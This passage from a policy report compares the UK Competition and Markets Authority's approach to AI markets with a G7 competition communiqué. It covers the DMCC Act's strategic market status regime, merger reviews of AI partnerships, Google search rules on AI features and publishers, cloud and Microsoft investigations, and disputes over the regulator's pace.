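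France returned to the control of key AI inputs at the Paris summit on 4 December 2026. The Autorité de la concurrence's *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7* (2026) records that both competition authorities and government representatives attended. The resources that the French authority had planned to cover included data and computing power, which had been on the members' list since Tokyo, and energy, which was a newer subject for a competition meeting.

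The Autorité de la concurrence announced the summit in short notices in French and English that link to a press release. The notices do not mention a joint statement, and it is unclear whether the members agreed one.

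## How the UK's approach to AI markets compares with the communiqué

The CMA began work on competition in AI well before the Rome meeting. It opened a review of foundation models in May 2023, published *AI Foundation Models: Initial Report* that September and issued an update paper in April 2024. Its concerns were similar to those in the communiqué, but the DMCC Act lets it turn some of the shared principles into binding rules.

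### The CMA's principles and the G7's

In the 2023 report the CMA proposed seven principles for AI markets: access, diversity, choice, flexibility, fair dealing, transparency and accountability. In 2024 it merged flexibility (the freedom to switch between models or use several) into choice, leaving six. The communiqué also has six principles, but the two lists do not match exactly.

| Communiqué principle | Closest CMA principle | Main difference |
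|---|---|---|
| Fair competition | Fair dealing | The CMA named self-preferencing, tying and bundling in the principle itself |
| Market entry and opportunity | Access | The CMA concentrated on inputs such as data and computing power |
| Consumer choice and interests | Choice | The CMA included business customers |
| Interoperability | None of its own | The CMA treated it as part of being able to switch |
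| Innovation | Diversity | The CMA wanted a lasting mix of business models, with both open and closed AI models |
| Transparency and accountability | Transparency; accountability | The CMA stressed the limits of AI models and responsibility for their output |

The CMA published its principles before the G7 authorities met in Tokyo in November 2023. In its 2024 update, the CMA warned about key inputs, incumbents and partnerships, and the same three warnings later appeared in the July 2024 joint statement and the communiqué.

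That order of events does not show that the others copied the CMA. FTC staff had already warned about data, skilled workers, computing power and bundling in a June 2023 blog post. Authorities that share an economic theory and talk regularly can easily arrive at similar lists.

The CMA was blunter than the G7. It counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, and its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said in April 2024 that "we have real concerns". The CMA's review was narrower than the G7's, since it left copyright and privacy largely to other bodies.

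### From principles to binding rules

The DMCC Act gives digital markets powers to the CMA as a whole. The DMU carries out much of the work, and a committee of the CMA's board oversees the main decisions.

The CMA must start with a "digital activity", such as providing general search. According to the CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025), only firms with turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide can qualify. To decide whether a firm's market power is substantial and entrenched, the CMA looks at least five years ahead. It can find that a firm has a position of strategic significance if the firm is very large in the activity, if many other firms rely on it, if it could extend its power into other activities, or if it can strongly influence how other firms behave.

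The CMA has nine months to investigate and must consult the public on any proposal to designate. A designation normally lasts five years. It is not a finding of wrongdoing and does not automatically impose any rules.

To change the firm's behaviour, the CMA has to consult again and impose a conduct requirement. Each requirement must be proportionate and serve at least one of three aims: fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. It must also be of a type listed in the Act, such as a rule against self-preferencing or restricting interoperability.

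For deeper problems, the CMA can make a pro-competition intervention. It must first investigate whether some feature of the activity harms competition, and can then order remedies as far-reaching as separating part of a business. The duty to report deals in advance covers certain share purchases worth at least £25 million. A firm that breaks a conduct requirement risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, with further daily penalties if it continues.

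These powers suit some of the communiqué's principles better than others. For a designated activity, the CMA can enforce much of the communiqué's guidance on fair competition, choice, interoperability and transparency. It can help new companies enter by removing obstacles, but it cannot build a public computing centre for them. It can weigh innovation as a benefit when it designs a rule, but innovation is not one of the three aims.

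The larger gap is that the CMA cannot set conduct requirements for OpenAI, Anthropic or Nvidia, because no company has SMS in foundation models, AI chips or cloud computing. A small developer would fail the turnover test, and a large one's market power might be too recent to count as entrenched.

General law still applies to these companies. According to a UK note in the OECD's *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026), the CMA has been able since April 2025 to rule that a company has broken certain consumer laws and to fine it, without going to court. The CMA has also published guidance on using AI agents without breaking consumer law. It can therefore act on false claims about an AI product whether or not the seller has SMS. But it has no general power to hold AI developers responsible for everything their models produce.

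### AI partnerships: five reviews

The CMA investigated AI partnerships under ordinary merger law, which lets it consider a deal's effect on competition only if the deal meets two conditions. First, one company must gain at least "material influence" over another's policy, or move from influence to control. Second, the deal must be large enough in the UK. At the time of these investigations, this usually meant that the target had UK turnover above £70 million, or that the deal created or increased a combined share of at least 25% in some product or service. The CMA then asks whether there is a realistic prospect that the deal will substantially lessen competition.

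| Partnership | Decision | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft/Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence | Outside merger law |
| Microsoft/Inflection | September 2024 | A merger, but no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition | Cleared |
| Amazon/Anthropic | September 2024 | Too small under the UK turnover and share tests; influence left undecided | Outside merger law |
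| Google/Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Outside merger law |
| Microsoft/OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no later move to control | Outside merger law |

The Inflection review was the only one to assess the effect on competition. In March 2024 Microsoft had hired Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of its staff, and had licensed its technology. The CMA decided that a team and its know-how could amount to a business, so hiring them could count as a merger. This partly addresses the G7's concern that such deals escape review. The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot was a weak competitor.

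The same deal shows that G7 members can share a concern without all being able to act on it. The Bundeskartellamt also concluded that hiring a team could be a merger, but it could not review the deal because Inflection did too little business in Germany. The European Commission dropped its planned review after a court ruling limited the cases that member states could refer to it.

The OpenAI case took the CMA 15 months. Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019, and the CMA had to decide whether this had since become control, especially after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023. The CMA found that Microsoft had not gained control, partly because OpenAI had come to depend less on it for computing power. Joel Bamford, who led the CMA's mergers work, warned against reading the decision as clearing the partnership of competition concerns,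 because the CMA had never assessed whether it harmed competition.

Parliament has since slightly expanded the CMA's power to review deals. Since January 2025, the CMA has also been able to review a deal in which one company alone has a 33% UK share and more than £350 million in UK turnover, provided the other has a link to the UK. This would make some AI investments easier to review, though the CMA would still have to show material influence. The separate reporting duty for SMS firms depends on shareholdings and votes, so it could fail to cover a deal like Inflection's.

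### Google search: AI answers and Gemini

The CMA has done the most about large companies extending their power into AI. It designated Google in general search and search advertising on 10 October 2025, after finding that Google handled more than 90% of UK search queries.

The designation covers AI Overviews (the generated summaries on Google's results page) and AI Mode (a conversational version of search). Google agreed that both were part of search. The Gemini assistant was harder to classify. At the start of the investigation, the CMA had proposed to include Gemini whenever the assistant used Google's search infrastructure.

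The CMA changed its mind after studying how Gemini works. For a minority of prompts, Gemini sends a query to Google Search and combines the results with other material to write an answer. The CMA reasoned that Gemini was in this respect a user of search, much like an outside company that buys search results. The evidence from users was mixed. Queries to the main AI assistants totalled between 5% and 10% of Google Search's volume, and Gemini's share was less than 1%. People who used assistants also kept using search engines, sometimes to check the assistant's answers.

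News publishers were among those who wanted Gemini included, while the consumer group Which? supported leaving it out. The CMA promised to consult before adding it. Leaving Gemini out was reasonable on the 2025 figures, but those figures soon became dated. In September 2026 the CMA (2026) wrote that people were "increasingly using" AI assistants as their search service. This does not settle whether Gemini should be included, because ChatGPT's growth weakens the case that Google's power is entrenched, and Gemini's growth could strengthen it.

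Although Gemini was left out, the CMA's first conduct requirement, imposed on 3 June 2026, still partly affects it. The requirement covers the material that Google collects from websites for search. According to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), publishers must be able to withhold this material from Google's generative AI, including Gemini and Vertex AI, its platform for business customers. The controls cover training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and the retrieval of pages to support an answer. Google may not demote publishers in its ordinary search results for opting out.

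Google must also explain how it uses the material, give publishers figures on how users engage with it in AI search features, and credit sources clearly. The CMA gave it up to nine months to make all the changes. The requirement brings the CMA close to the communiqué's concern for creators, an issue the CMA's foundation model review had mostly left to others.

The CMA does not require Google to pay publishers. It expects that publishers who can refuse to let Google use their content will be able to negotiate better terms. That may work for a large newspaper group, but a small site has little bargaining power if Google doesn't need its content. Publishers had asked for separate controls for each AI feature and each use, but the CMA saw no convincing case for controls that detailed. It did extend the controls to cover fine-tuning after publishers complained, and has said it may bring forward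 further measures on "a fair exchange of value".

Two more requirements followed on 17 June. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features. The CMA says the other legally requires Google to offer its existing tool for moving a user's search data to another service.

A fourth, still a proposal, would require Google to show people a choice of search services when they first use an Android phone or open Chrome, and to prompt them again every year. AI assistants that met certain criteria could be among the options. EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026) reported that Google opposed including them and OpenAI supported wider eligibility, while the search engine DuckDuckGo feared that the method of allocating places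 would favour large AI apps. The CMA expected to decide by the end of 2026.

None of this gives rivals the inputs they lack. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI, 2026) told the CMA that the regulator's January proposals would do little to make critical data available or to let competitors offer search built on Google's results. The CMA had itself found that Google's data advantage was a barrier to competitors, including some AI assistants, but its rules so far do not adequately address that barrier.

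### Mobile platforms, cloud services and Microsoft

The CMA designated Apple and Google in mobile platforms on 22 October 2025. In February 2026 both offered commitments on how they review and rank apps and use developers' data, and Apple also offered a process for developers to request access to iPhone functions. The law firm Kennedys pointed out in *The UK digital markets regime in action* that these commitments are not formal conduct requirements, though the CMA could impose them if the companies break the commitments.

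Since then the CMA has consulted on rules about directing users to offers outside the app stores and about access to the iPhone's contactless payment chip. On AI in phones, *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets* says only that the CMA will monitor its adoption and consider further action. Access to phone functions could matter a great deal to independent AI assistants, which are less useful if they cannot read a calendar or send a message.

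Cloud computing is closer to the communiqué's first concern, control of the inputs that AI developers need. In July 2025 an independent CMA inquiry group recommended that the CMA prioritise SMS investigations of Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), the two largest providers. On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board chose not to open them and accepted voluntary changes instead. According to the law firm Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, the companies would reduce or remove some "egress fees", the charges for moving data out of a cloud, and would apply in the UK the technical standards they had adopted to comply with the EU's Data Act.

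The board did decide to investigate Microsoft's business software, which includes Windows, Word, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot. The investigation opened on 14 May 2026 and is the CMA's most direct use of the new regime to examine AI. The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft* reported that the CMA was asking whether rival AI providers could connect to Microsoft's software and examining Copilot's default settings. Both issues relate to the communiqué's concern about tying.

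On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft, while AWS remains outside the regime. The proposal covers five digital activities, and the areas for possible further work include AI features and cloud licensing, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision.

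### The dispute over pace

Political pressure on the CMA grew soon after it gained its new powers. In January 2025 ministers replaced its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, as interim chair. In May the government issued a "strategic steer", which sets priorities for the CMA but does not decide its cases. It asked the CMA to support growth and investment, use its digital powers flexibly and proportionately, and avoid duplicating foreign action that already solves the problem in the UK. Andrea Coscelli had recognised in 2021 that foreign cases could solve problems in the UK, but the steer made this a reason for the CMA to hold back.

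The CMA faced pressure from the United States. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign digital taxes and rules that burden American companies, and in August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports. Every company that the CMA has designated or proposed to designate is American. No public evidence shows that the threats changed a particular decision, and the CMA designated Google and Apple two months after the August threat. The threats may still have made voluntary settlements more attractive.

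Critics see a retreat from the CMA's 2024 language, and the cloud decision is their best example. The law firm Steptoe wrote in *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* that the CMA was turning from "ball-breaker to deal-maker". Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, argued in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* that voluntary arrangements outside the SMS framework would have no real impact. Civo competes with Microsoft and Amazon, so it has an interest in stronger action.

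Others think the CMA does too much. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, objected that the publisher requirement would bind one company while other AI developers faced only general law. It also argued that copyright law was better suited to settling disputes over the use of content, and that earlier choice screens had modest, short-lived effects. The complaint about unequal treatment is partly an objection to the whole regime, because Parliament designed it for the most powerful firms.

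The CMA defends its approach by saying that it picks the quickest effective tool for each problem. In March 2026 it wrote that it wanted the greatest possible impact "as quickly and proportionately as possible". Kip Meek, who had chaired the cloud inquiry that recommended the investigations, told The Stack that the board's choice was "perfectly sensible and pragmatic" (*AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*).

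The search case partly supports this argument. Almost 17 months passed between the start of the investigation and the first conduct requirement, and Google then had up to nine more months to comply. Cloud customers could benefit from lower fees much sooner. But if AWS broke its promises, the CMA could not fine it. The CMA would have to open an SMS investigation, designate the company and consult on a rule, which could easily take more than a year.

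The CMA reviewed the cloud changes after six months. According to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026), it concluded in October that further action could improve choice for UK customers. In November it began asking cloud developers about two technologies that affect how easily they can work across providers: systems that control who may access a service, and Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines.
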